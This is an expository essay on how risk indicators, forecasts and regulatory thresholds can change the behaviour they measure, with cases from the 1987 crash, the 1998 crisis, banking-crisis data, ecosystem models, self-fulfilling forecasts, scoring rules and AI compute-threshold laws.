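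On Monday 19 October 1987, American shares lost more than a fifth of their value. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling more as prices fall. According to Danielsson's 2025 account, it covered $60 billion to $90 billion of investments, about 3 percent of the market. Prices had fallen 10 percent between Wednesday and Friday the previous week. Following the strategy exactly would have meant selling $12 billion by then, but these investors had sold only $4 billion, so they still had a lot to sell on Monday. *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* attributes 12 to 24 percent of that day's selling in the main share-index futures contract to portfolio insurance.

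It is uncertain whether sales on this scale could explain the crash, because an estimate of their effect changed substantially between drafts. In a draft of *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2013) predicted from the quantities sold that prices would fall about half as far as they did. In the final version (2023), they found that their predictions were consistent with the actual fall.

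The international evidence is harder to reconcile with portfolio insurance as the main cause. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, found that 19 of 23 national markets fell by more than 20 percent that month. In local currency, the American fall was the fifth smallest, and several Asian markets began to fall sharply before the American market did. The economist Robert Shiller also doubted that portfolio insurance had changed investors' behaviour enough to cause the crash. Portfolio insurance probably sped up the American fall, as Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* concludes, but there is little reason to think it started a worldwide crash.

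The 1998 crisis is closer to the theory, because by then many banks used similar risk models and limits. When Russia defaulted on its debt on 17 August, volatility in some markets more than doubled. Banks breached their limits and sold risky assets at the same time. The best-known casualty was Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose assets had reached 31 times its capital. According to its risk model, the chance of losing all its capital within a year was about one in a trillion trillion. But other firms had copied its trades, so they were selling the same assets as the fund. Its capital fell from $2.3 billion to $600 million in the first three weeks of September, and the Federal Reserve organised a rescue by other firms.

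Danielsson's 2001 paper says in one place that Value-at-Risk limits escalated the crisis, and in another that there is "some evidence" that regulation did. The more cautious wording is better, because the paper does not compare banks that had reached their limits with banks that had not, and a heavily indebted fund would have had to sell when its lenders demanded more collateral, whatever the regulators' rules. The crisis is good evidence that forced selling can spread losses, but weaker evidence that Value-at-Risk limits were responsible.

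### Calm markets and later banking crises

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand's model also suggests that low volatility can be dangerous. If a bank holds as much as its Value-at-Risk limit allows and volatility halves, it can double its portfolio with the same capital. Its Value-at-Risk is then still at the limit, but the bank is more exposed to a sudden fall in prices.

Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018), in *Learning from History*, tested whether calm markets come before banking crises. They collected a list of 259 banking crises, along with monthly share prices from 60 countries that went back to 1800 for Britain and the United States. For each country and year, they calculated how far volatility was above or below its trend. They estimated the trend using only earlier data, so the indicator contained only information available at the time.

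Once the researchers adjusted for income, inflation, public debt and political institutions, unusually low volatility predicted crises, but the level of volatility did not. When volatility had averaged one percentage point below its trend for five years, the chance of a crisis starting the following year was about 1 percentage point higher, a large effect given that the average chance is 2.9 percent a year. The effect was smaller when they used only the last year (0.64 points) or a ten-year average (0.84), so the danger seems to build up over several calm years. In more recent data, low volatility also came before unusually high lending and bank borrowing, as the theory predicts, although the result for bank borrowing relies on only 118 observations.

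Low volatility on its own scored 76 on an accuracy scale where a coin toss scores 50 and a perfect indicator scores 100. At that accuracy, a cut-off that caught 70 percent of crises might also give an alarm in about 30 percent of other years. Because crises are so rare, only about one alarm in 15 would come in the year before a crisis. *Low Risk as a Predictor of Financial Crises* (2018), by the same researchers, argues that high volatility is not a good alternative, because the crisis has usually begun by the time it appears.

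The relationship was absent before the First World War, when few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships. It was also absent in a sample of 24 richer countries from 1967 to 2006, which the researchers attribute to the small number of crises in that sample. The relationship is a correlation, so something else, such as cheap credit, could cause both calm markets and later crises. It did hold after adjustments for interest rates and the amount of credit in the economy.

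### Steady lakes, steady catches and small fires

Ecologists have found a similar effect in models of managed ecosystems. In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) simulated a lake, a fishery and a cattle range, each of which can shift suddenly into a worse state. In each case, a manager tried to reduce year-to-year variation.

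Phosphorus feeds algae in the lake. The water stays clear if less than 1.47 grams per square metre enters each year, and becomes permanently murky above 1.84 grams. The manager of a sewage plant offsets recent ups and downs in phosphorus input by releasing slightly more or less of it. This reduces variation from one year to the next but increases the slower swings that last more than about six years. Phosphorus accumulates in the lake, so a long run of high years is more dangerous than a single high year, and the lake turns murky at a lower average input than if the manager did nothing.

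In the fishery model, keeping the catch steady made the fish population collapse at a lower rate of fishing. In the cattle range model, managers kept the amount of grass steady by controlling woody plants, and the grass then disappeared with fewer cattle. In all three models, the measured variation improved while the safe range shrank. Steadying the catch also raised the average harvest slightly, which explains some of the damage to the fishery, but the lake model doesn't have this complication. These are simulations of simplified systems, so they show that the effect is possible but not how common it is.

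Fire suppression in dry forests is a more familiar case. Suppose a forest gains one unit of dead wood and undergrowth a year, and a small fire burns it off every ten years. If firefighters put out nine fires in a row, the tenth has 100 units of fuel instead of 10 and may kill large trees that would have survived the small fires. For the 99 years before that fire, the policy would have looked like a success because so little area burned. In real forests, some of the fuel rots, and hot, dry weather also makes fires worse. The effect is strongest where small fires used to be frequent. In forests that naturally burn only once in a century or more, suppression has had less time to change the amount of fuel.

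### Early-warning signals and how managers remove them

Many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden shift. Disturbances then pile up, which makes the system more variable. Suppose that a fraction *a* of any deviation remains after one year, and that new shocks arrive every year. The variance settles at:

variance of the shocks ÷ (1 − a²)

If half of each deviation remains after a year, the variance is about 1.3 times that of the shocks. The ratio rises to 5.3 if 90 percent remains and to 50 if 99 percent remains. Rising variance and slower recovery are therefore possible early-warning signals, and Carpenter and colleagues say they apply to a wide range of ecosystems.

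Both signals can give false alarms. If the shocks become twice as large, the variance quadruples, even though the system recovers as quickly as before. A designer can rule this out by measuring the speed of recovery as well, but that takes a lot of data. With 50 yearly observations, the estimate of *a* is typically wrong by about 0.1, so an apparent increase from 0.5 to 0.7 could easily be chance. Shocks that last several years can also look like slow recovery.

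Warning signals can also miss a real shift. One large shock can push a system into a different state while it is still recovering quickly from small ones, or conditions can change too fast for anyone to collect enough data. Danielsson notes that automatic selling rules have no visible effect until the amount of selling passes some unknown threshold.

Intervening to reduce a warning signal can hide the fact that a system recovers slowly on its own. Suppose that 90 percent of each deviation would remain after a year, but a manager cancels enough of it to leave only half. The variance falls from 5.3 times that of the shocks to 1.3 times, the same as in a system that recovers well by itself. The system is steadier for as long as the manager can keep this up. But if the money or staff run out, it goes back to recovering slowly, and nobody watching the variance would have known how much it depended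 on help. The amount of intervention needed to keep the system steady would be a better indicator than the variance.

Low variation is a warning sign for banks, while rising variation is one for lakes. These signs can belong to different stages of the same process, since danger can build up for years during a calm period and variation may increase only when the shift is close. A designer who uses variation as an indicator therefore has to say which stage it is meant to detect and how much time a warning would leave.

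### Designing a rule for the whole system

Organisations would be less likely to react identically if each used its own model, but common standards make comparison and enforcement possible. BP's refineries counted overdue inspections in different ways, so nobody could compare their counts, and a bank that chooses its own risk model can choose one that makes its risk look low. Differences between models can be large, so a supervisor could hardly tell whether a bank had chosen its method honestly or because the results were convenient. In Danielsson's 2001 survey, one standard method produced anything from 0.37 to 2.18 times the expected number of days with losses above Value-at-Risk, depending on the asset and the amount of past data.

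This is a good argument for common definitions and data, but it does not require everyone to act on one model in the same way. Supervisors can collect the same figures from every bank, run several models on them, and look into large differences between the results. Danielsson himself thought in 2001 that a crude common capital ratio might be the only workable rule for the time being. Such a ratio does not tighten when measured volatility rises, which removes one source of forced selling, but a fixed ratio can still force sales, as it did for the bank in his share-price example. A choice of models does not guarantee different behaviour either, since the investors who used portfolio insurance in 1987 had chosen it freely.

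Whatever the rule, a long run of quiet readings should prompt a search for what may be building up, such as debt in banks or fuel in forests. Most calm periods in the banking study did not end in a crisis the following year, so quiet readings do not prove danger. But a designer should not relax a limit because of low readings unless separate measurements show that the underlying exposure is low too.

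The designer has to test the rule on the whole system as well as on each member. A bank that sells a third of its portfolio when volatility rises protects itself, and a regulator who examined banks one at a time would approve. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand call it a fallacy of composition to conclude from this that the system is safe. In a system test, every member follows the rule at once, and the test includes the effects of their actions on one another. Suppose, for instance, that each extra point of perceived volatility creates 1.2 more points if the whole market follows the rule, and proportionally less if only part of it does.

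| Share of the market following the rule | Response | Final rise after an initial half point |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 0.60 | 1.25 points |
| 75% | 0.90 | 5 points |
| 90% | 1.08 | Keeps rising |

A trial at a few banks would reveal almost nothing about this danger, although trials at a few sites are a good way to detect gaming. The designer will rarely know the true response, so the test should cover a range of possible responses to find the point where the outcome suddenly gets worse.

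If the rule fails the test, the designer can give members more time to comply, so that they do not all have to sell in the same week. The designer can also exempt some investors, who could then buy when the others sell. Danielsson considered unregulated hedge funds essential for this reason, though Long-Term Capital Management shows that a hedge fund with too much debt can be forced to sell too. Regulators can also make banks build up extra capital in good years and let them use it in bad ones.

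Permission to use a required reserve is essential. Danielsson and colleagues retell Goodhart's story of a tired traveller who arrives in a town at night and finds one taxi at the station. The driver refuses to take him because a local regulation requires a taxi to be at the stand at all times.

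## Publishing forecasts and warnings that change their own outcome

Banks react to volatility they can see in market prices, whether or not anyone publishes a forecast. But a health agency or safety regulator has to decide what to publish, and people's reactions can make its forecast more or less accurate. A prediction is self-fulfilling if it makes the predicted event more likely and self-defeating if it makes the event less likely.

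The American sociologist Robert Merton made self-fulfilling predictions famous in 1948. These predictions are false at first and become true because people act on them. The standard example is a sound bank that fails because depositors hear it is about to fail and withdraw their money.

Philosophers later defined such predictions as ones that publication turns from false to true, or from true to false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, argues that this definition is too narrow. He imagines an election in which Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin, so Smith is more than 99.9 percent likely to win. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones, making Jones more than 99.9 percent likely to win. The older definition would exclude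 this case because Jones could have won anyway. Kopec calls a prediction weakly reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the event. This definition suits catastrophes better because forecasts of them are usually probabilities.

### How strongly people react

Some French overseas territories used to vote after exit polls from mainland France had made the result public. Rebecca Morton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that knowing the result reduced turnout there by about 11 percentage points. People who still voted were also more likely to choose the expected winner. An ordinary forecast leaves more doubt than an exit poll, so its effect is probably smaller. In an American survey experiment, Besco (2016) found that party supporters were less likely to back a candidate who was far behind in the polls, especially if they often told others how they would vote. Michelson notes that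 a forecast can change how individuals vote without changing who wins.

Reactions to an epidemic can be much larger. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone-location records to study American shopping in the spring of 2020. Visits to businesses fell by about 60 percent, and legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points of that. Most of the fall came from people's own choices, and visits fell further in counties that reported more COVID-19 deaths. People were reacting to news about deaths, so the study shows how much information about risk can change behaviour, but not how much a forecast adds.

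### Why a good warning can look wrong

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that, without further efforts to stop the disease, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for under-reporting. By the end of the epidemic in 2016, all of West Africa had reported about 28,600 cases.

The estimate was for a world without any further response, but governments, aid agencies and West African communities did respond. The low count therefore does not show whether the estimate was right, because the response may have slowed the spread of Ebola or the model may have exaggerated how fast it would spread.

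Probabilities make it clearer when a forecaster can fairly use this defence. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of a disaster at 30 percent without action and 5 percent with it, while a sceptic puts it at 5 percent either way. If the government acts and nothing happens, the outcome favours neither, because both gave it a 95 percent chance. If the government does nothing and no disaster follows, the outcome is weak evidence against the forecaster, who gave it a 70 percent chance while the sceptic gave it 95 percent. Five ignored warnings without a disaster would favour the sceptic by about 4.6 to 1.

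A forecaster who says that action prevented the disaster has to show that people acted in time, and that what they did could have reduced the risk enough to explain the outcome. Comparing places that acted early with places that acted late can help. If the forecaster can show this, the absence of a disaster doesn't count against the forecast, but it still isn't evidence that the forecast was right.

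Publishing a forecast can also change whether, and how strongly, the outcome supports the theory behind it. In another of Kopec's examples, an analyst has a theory about how one of three voters will vote, and uses it to predict the winner. If the analyst says nothing, the predicted result is three times as likely if the theory is true as if it is false. Announcing the prediction can change that ratio to 2, ¾ or 4, depending on who reacts and how, so the same result could be weaker evidence for the theory, evidence against it, or stronger evidence for it.

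Forecasters may also overlook the response entirely. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Stefan Schubert uses "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts of resource shortages, and fears about the Y2K bug. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that some experts may leave out the response deliberately. Climate scientists, for example, may worry that including new policies in a forecast would reduce the alarm that leads to those policies.

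Sleepwalk bias is a good reason to ask whether a forecast allows for people's reactions, but it does not justify discounting every forecast of disaster by a standard amount. Schubert chose examples of predicted disasters that did not happen. A list of wars and famines that people foresaw and failed to prevent would suggest the opposite bias.

### Finding a forecast that stays correct

A forecaster can allow for people's reactions by looking for a self-consistent forecast, which is still correct after people have reacted to it. Suppose publishing a risk of p makes the true risk 0.4 − 0.3p. A forecaster first publishes 40 percent, the risk if people expected no danger, and then publishes the true risk that results from each forecast as the next forecast.

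| Published risk | True risk after people react |
|---|---|
| 40% | 28% |
| 28% | 31.6% |
| 31.6% | 30.5% |
| 30.5% | 30.8% |

Each forecast is 30 percent as far from the self-consistent forecast as the one before it. The series therefore soon settles at 0.4 ÷ 1.3, or about 31 percent, where the published risk equals the true risk.

*The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), and a paper by the American social scientist Herbert Simon in the same year showed that, under fairly general conditions, there is a forecast that remains correct after it is published. The outcome must stay within limits and change continuously as the forecast changes. For a single probability, the true risk cannot be below a forecast of 0 percent or above a forecast of 100 percent, so on a graph of true risk against published risk, an unbroken curve must meet the line where the two are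 equal. Both papers used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer that extends this result to many numbers at once.

A forecaster can know that a self-consistent forecast exists without knowing what it is. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast. If people in the example reacted only half as strongly, the self-consistent forecast would be about 35 percent instead of 31.

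A sudden jump in the response to a forecast can leave no correct forecast to publish. Suppose the government acts only if the published risk is 20 percent or more, and the true risk is 5 percent with action and 30 percent without. Any forecast of 20 percent or more makes the true risk 5 percent, and any lower forecast makes it 30 percent, so every number is wrong once published. Forecasts that name an outcome, such as the winner of an election, can fail in the same way if naming either candidate makes the other win. Economies without obvious jumps can have a similar problem. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

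If the government's response is less predictable, a correct forecast exists again. Suppose the government's chance of acting rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 15 percent to certainty at 25 percent. The correct forecast is then about 19.3 percent, which gives the government a 43 percent chance of acting. But a forecaster will not reach it by repeatedly publishing the true risk that the last forecast produced. Starting from a forecast of 19 percent, the true risk is 20 percent, then 17.5, 23.8, 8.1 and 30 percent, after which it alternates between 5 and 30 percent.

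*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* reaches the more optimistic result that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions affect events. This is compatible with the cut-off example if accuracy means being right on average over many forecasts. If the same situation kept recurring, a forecaster could publish slightly more than 20 percent two times in five and slightly less the other three. The disaster would then happen in about 20 percent of cases. This approach helps little with a catastrophe that can happen only once, and it would leave the decision to act to chance.

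### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem in models that are retrained on new data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The paper gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because its model rates them as risky, which makes default more likely.

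They distinguish two goals for such a model. A stable model has the smallest average error on the outcomes that its own use produces, so retraining on those outcomes does not change it. An optimal model has the smallest average error when every model is judged on the outcomes its own use would produce, so it may be one that makes outcomes easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if:

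sensitivity of outcomes < curvature of the penalty ÷ smoothness constant

Sensitivity is how much the outcomes shift when the model changes. Curvature is how steeply the penalty for error rises on either side of the best model, and the smoothness constant limits how quickly the slope of the penalty can change. For a single probability and a squared-error penalty, the condition is that a one-point change in the forecast must change the true risk by less than one point. The 0.4 − 0.3p example meets this condition because each point changes the risk by 0.3 points. The uncertain government example fails it because, near 19.3 percent, each point changes the risk by 2.5 points. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) still describes a limit of this kind as the standard requirement. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, covers extensions to several models that retrain at once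 and to people who lose trust after inaccurate predictions.

A stable forecast can still be undesirable. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Under the response to forecasts that the paper assumes, 10, 60 and 90 percent are all self-consistent, meaning that publishing any of them makes the probability of a run match the forecast. With repeated publication, the forecast settles at 10 percent if it starts below 60 and at 90 percent if it starts above. The newspaper's first guess could therefore determine whether the bank is likely to survive, and its later forecasts would be accurate either way.

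### Keeping forecasters honest

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score for reporting what they believe, as long as the forecast does not affect the event. One common rule, the Brier score, counts the event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and penalises the squared difference from the forecast. If the published risk is p and the true risk is f, the expected penalty is:

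(p − f)² + f × (1 − f)

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when the risk is 50 percent. A forecaster who can influence the risk can reduce the second part by pushing the risk away from 50 percent.

In the 0.4 − 0.3p example, the honest forecast of 30.8 percent has an expected penalty of 0.2130. Publishing 34.4 percent instead lowers the true risk to 29.7 percent and the penalty to 0.2109, so exaggerating slightly improves the forecaster's score and makes the public slightly safer. But if the true risk were 0.9 − 0.3p, the self-consistent forecast would be 69.2 percent and the best-scoring one 65.6 percent, which would raise the true risk to 70.3 percent. The forecaster would then score better by understating the risk, because a more likely disaster is easier to predict.

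Oesterheld and colleagues showed that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule. For each rule, there are ways the outcome can respond to the forecast that keep the honest forecast from getting the best score, and under fairly mild assumptions the honest forecast almost never gets it. In their simulations of 948 random responses with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, on a scale where two forecasts that are each certain of a different outcome are about 1.41 apart.

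For events with two outcomes, they found rules that make the error as small as desired, but the stakes have to vary enormously. An expert might risk millions of dollars by misreporting one probability and a few cents by misreporting another. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error if the designer knows only the maximum strength of the response. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that discourages it in a model that includes audits.

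Forecasters who cannot profit from their own influence have less reason to manipulate. In Oesterheld and colleagues' market model, the price ends up close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has only a small effect on it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, propose estimating the unpredictable part of the penalty and subtracting it, so that forecasters gain nothing by making events more predictable. Their method needs at least two observed outcomes for every action that anyone takes, which would be easy to get for traffic forecasts but not for catastrophes.

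### Forecasts for each course of action

The cut-off example has a correct pair of forecasts, 30 percent without action and 5 percent with it, even though no single forecast is correct. If the government applies its 20 percent rule to the no-action figure, it acts, the true risk falls to 5 percent, and both forecasts remain correct.

This works if the action is the only way the forecast affects the outcome, and if nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. If the published figure also leads people to leave the city, the forecaster has to specify how many leave, or the pair will be wrong too. A common cause can also mislead the forecaster. If a town raises its flood barriers only in years of deep snow upstream, floods may be more common in those years even though the barriers help. A forecaster who relied on that record could conclude that the barriers made floods more likely.

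Conditional forecasts can also explain disagreements. Two experts might agree that the risk is 30 percent if the government doesn't act and 5 percent if it does, but one thinks the government is 90 percent likely to act and the other thinks 10 percent. Their overall forecasts would be 7.5 and 27.5 percent. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that hidden assumptions like these account for some of the disagreement about the risks of AI.

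The 2014 Ebola estimate was conditional too. The agency also estimated that the epidemic could be almost over by the same January if about 70 percent of patients were in treatment units or other settings that limited spread. Anyone judging its forecasts should compare the outcome with the scenario closest to what people did.

The main weakness of conditional forecasts is that only the forecast for the chosen action can be scored. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a government chooses between a policy with a 50 percent chance of success and one with a 25 percent chance. An honest forecaster would lead the government to choose the better policy, and would expect a Brier penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster instead claims that the better policy has only a 20 percent chance, the government chooses the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected penalty falls to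 0.19. The false forecast is never scored because nobody tries the better policy. Similarly, a forecaster who wants the government to act can exaggerate the risk of doing nothing.

Decision markets have the same weakness. People trade contracts on what will happen under each option, and the decision maker chooses the option with the best prices, after which contracts on the other options are usually cancelled. One remedy is to choose at random occasionally, so that every option has some chance of being chosen, and to give more weight to the scores of options that are rarely chosen.

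When the threat is a catastrophe, even a little randomness adds to the harm. Suppose a government follows the market's advice to act in 99% of cases and randomly does nothing in the other 1%. Over 1,000 threats with the risks above, it would ignore about ten and suffer about 2.5 more disasters than if it had always acted. Those ten outcomes would still give only a rough estimate of the risk of inaction, with a typical error of about 14 percentage points. Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that people often cannot commit to choosing a sufficiently bad action at random. If traders expect the government to break its promise to randomize, they have no reason to be honest about the option it will never choose.

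Hudson's alternative is to have at least two forecasters and score each one relative to the others. If one of them steers the government towards a more predictable action, the others' scores improve just as much, so steering gives no advantage. Hudson proved that, with a suitable decision rule, the government chooses the action it would prefer if it knew the truth. However, the main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which is unrealistic for a new kind of catastrophe. Forecasters also still have only a weak reason to be accurate about options that the government rejects.

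A designer can also test forecasters on smaller events that happen more often, such as local outbreaks where some districts acted and others did not. If the districts faced similar dangers to begin with, comparing the two groups would show whether forecasters understand how well the action works, although the result might not carry over to a much larger outbreak.

### The Doomsday Clock as an estimate and as a warning

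An estimate should be judged by whether it is correct, and a warning by whether people respond usefully. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists mainly uses its Doomsday Clock as a warning, although the Clock looks like an estimate. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had helped build the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin in 1945, and it created the Clock two years later. The time left before midnight represents how close humanity is to destroying itself.

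On 27 January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Science and Security Board set the Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight, four seconds closer than before and the closest ever (UChicago News, *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026*, 2026). The board cited a nuclear arms race, climate change, biological threats and AI, among other dangers (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026).

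The setting is nearly meaningless as an estimate because it gives no probability or date and does not define midnight precisely enough for anyone to check it. The time left fell by about 4.5 percent, but this does not mean that the risk of any particular event rose by that much. Martyl Langsdorf, the artist who designed the Clock, chose the original setting of seven minutes because "it looked good to my eye," according to Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again*. The article, written when the Clock stood at three minutes, also raised the question of whether the board would eventually have to move it by seconds, as it now does.

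These criticisms matter less if the Clock is a warning. UChicago News' *The Doomsday Clock, explained* calls it a metaphor meant to warn the public and inspire action. A scientist who defended it in The New Republic's *What Even Is The Doomsday Clock?* argued that governments will do nothing about dangers that do not worry the public. But the Bulletin also calls the Clock a "universally recognized indicator" of the world's vulnerability, which encourages people to treat it as a measurement.

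The Bulletin itself said that Russia, China, the United States and other major countries had become more aggressive instead of heeding the previous year's warning. This does not prove that the Clock had no effect, because nobody can observe what those countries would have done without it. The board's specific requests are easier to check. For example, it asked the United States and Russia to resume talks on limiting their arsenals, and all nuclear-armed states to keep to the moratorium on explosive tests. If they did so, historians could look for evidence that the warning had influenced them.

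A government should not make any legal duty depend on the Doomsday Clock's setting. The people who set it want governments to act, so they would then have a reason to move the hands whenever they thought action was needed.

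## Setting thresholds and tying them to action

A threshold is a value of an indicator at which a duty, restriction or review begins. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists can move the Doomsday Clock without obliging anyone to do anything, but crossing a threshold has consequences for a plant, a bank or an AI model. People therefore have a reason to stop just short of the threshold and to argue about who may declare that they have crossed it.

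### Where to put the line

The basic rule is to act when:

probability of disaster × loss that acting would avert > cost of acting

The probability threshold for acting is the cost of acting divided by the loss it would avert. If acting costs $1 billion and would avert a loss of $1,000 billion, a government should act whenever the probability of that loss is above 0.1 percent.

Almost every alarm raised at a probability of 0.1 percent will look like a mistake, because even if the forecasts are accurate, no disaster will follow about 999 of every 1,000. Acting on these alarms just breaks even, since 1,000 actions cost $1,000 billion and avert one disaster that would have cost as much. At a probability of 1 percent, about 990 of every 1,000 alarms are still false, but the same spending averts ten disasters.

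The cost of acting is usually much easier to estimate than the loss it would avert. If acting would only halve the damage, the threshold doubles to 0.2 percent. If the whole loss is ten times smaller than the government thought, the threshold rises to 1 percent. Publishing the estimates of cost and averted loss beside the threshold helps critics see which one they disagree with.

False alarms can also weaken later warnings. A forecaster who raises 100 alarms, each for a disaster with a 0.1 percent chance of happening, has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no disaster at all, and the public can't easily tell that forecaster from one who invents dangers. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that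 share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. Roughly three in four American tornado warnings were false, so the study does not show how people would react if 999 in 1,000 were. But if distrust halved the number of people who followed a warning, it would roughly halve the avertable loss, and the threshold for the next warning would have to double.

### Several steps instead of one

A government can avoid many costly false alarms by starting with a cheap response. Suppose it can run a $10 million check that detects 95 percent of real dangers and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless situations. If it runs the check after each of 1,000 alarms that have a 0.1 percent chance of being real, it will take the full $1 billion action about 51 times. The checks cost $10 billion, the actions cost $51 billion, and the 5 percent chance of missing the one real danger expected among the alarms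 adds an expected loss of $50 billion. The total is $111 billion, compared with $1,000 billion for acting on every alarm.

The same figures give two thresholds instead of one.

| Probability of disaster | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.006% (1 in 16,000) | Do nothing |
| 0.006% to 1.8% | Run the check, and act if it finds a danger |
| Above 1.8% | Act at once |

Below the first threshold, the check and its false positives cost more than the disasters it would prevent. Above the second, the probability would still exceed 0.1 percent after a reassuring result, so waiting for one is pointless. The first response can therefore begin at a much lower probability than would justify the full action, and the public sees far fewer expensive mistakes.

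Steps also weaken the incentive to stay just below a threshold. If crossing a single threshold costs a company $10 million, it might spend almost that much to stay below it. If the same cost is split into ten steps of $1 million, avoiding any one step is worth at most $1 million. But the regulator then has to define ten thresholds, and companies can dispute the measurement at each one.

### Automatic triggers and discretion

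An automatic trigger takes effect as soon as the indicator reaches the threshold. It is fast and predictable, and nobody can delay it to avoid embarrassment. But people can also anticipate it and act before it takes effect. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes when a main index fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. Regulators wanted to calm investors, but anyone who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell before the market closed. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, and the regulator then suspended it. Prices might have fallen sharply even without the rule.

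Discretion lets an official consider evidence that the rule's designers did not foresee. It also exposes the official to pressure, and people who lose by a decision can call it arbitrary. Lawmakers can combine discretion with a fixed threshold by making the threshold create a presumption that the company can contest, and by letting officials act below the threshold when they have a good reason. The European Union has taken this approach to AI.

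### Computing power as a threshold for AI

European and American lawmakers decide which AI models need extra scrutiny largely by the amount of arithmetic it took to train them. For a typical language model, this is about:

6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations.

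| Where | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU | More than 10²³ operations | Document the model and comply with copyright law |
| EU | More than 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission, and assess and reduce systemic risks |
| California and New York | More than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report on the model |
| California and New York | More than 10²⁶ operations, and yearly revenue above $500 million | Also publish safety protocols |

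European Commission guidelines set the lower European level, which applies only to models that can generate content such as text or images. Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets the higher one. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). California's law is already in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

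New York originally identified large developers by how much they spent on computation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that a later amendment replaced this with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The new test is hard to game because a company is unlikely to give up revenue just to stay below the threshold. But revenue is a weaker sign of danger than spending on computation, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a very capable model and still avoid the heaviest duties.

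Lawmakers based thresholds on training computation mainly for practical reasons. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that computation is easy to measure and detect, and that few companies make the necessary chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that it lets regulators intervene early. Developers have to plan the computation before training starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Large training runs are also hard to hide, because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks and use a lot of electricity. European regulators still begin with the developer's own estimate. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that developers must send the Commission this estimate and their method within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it.

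Two papers from 2024 set out much of the early debate. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relation between computation and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and she called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended computation as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look, but not as the basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs. None of the three treats the amount of computation as a measure of danger. They disagree over whether a crude filter is better than none, which depends on how many dangerous models the filter misses.

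### Distillation and computation at the time of use

Developers now have more ways to build a capable model with less training. One is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Another is to let a model do more computation each time someone uses it, for example by reasoning for longer or picking the best of many answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that does the extra computation. These figures are illustrative, but they would put the second model well below both the American threshold and the European one for systemic risk. The paper also found that no existing threshold law imposes duties based on the computation a model does when it is used.

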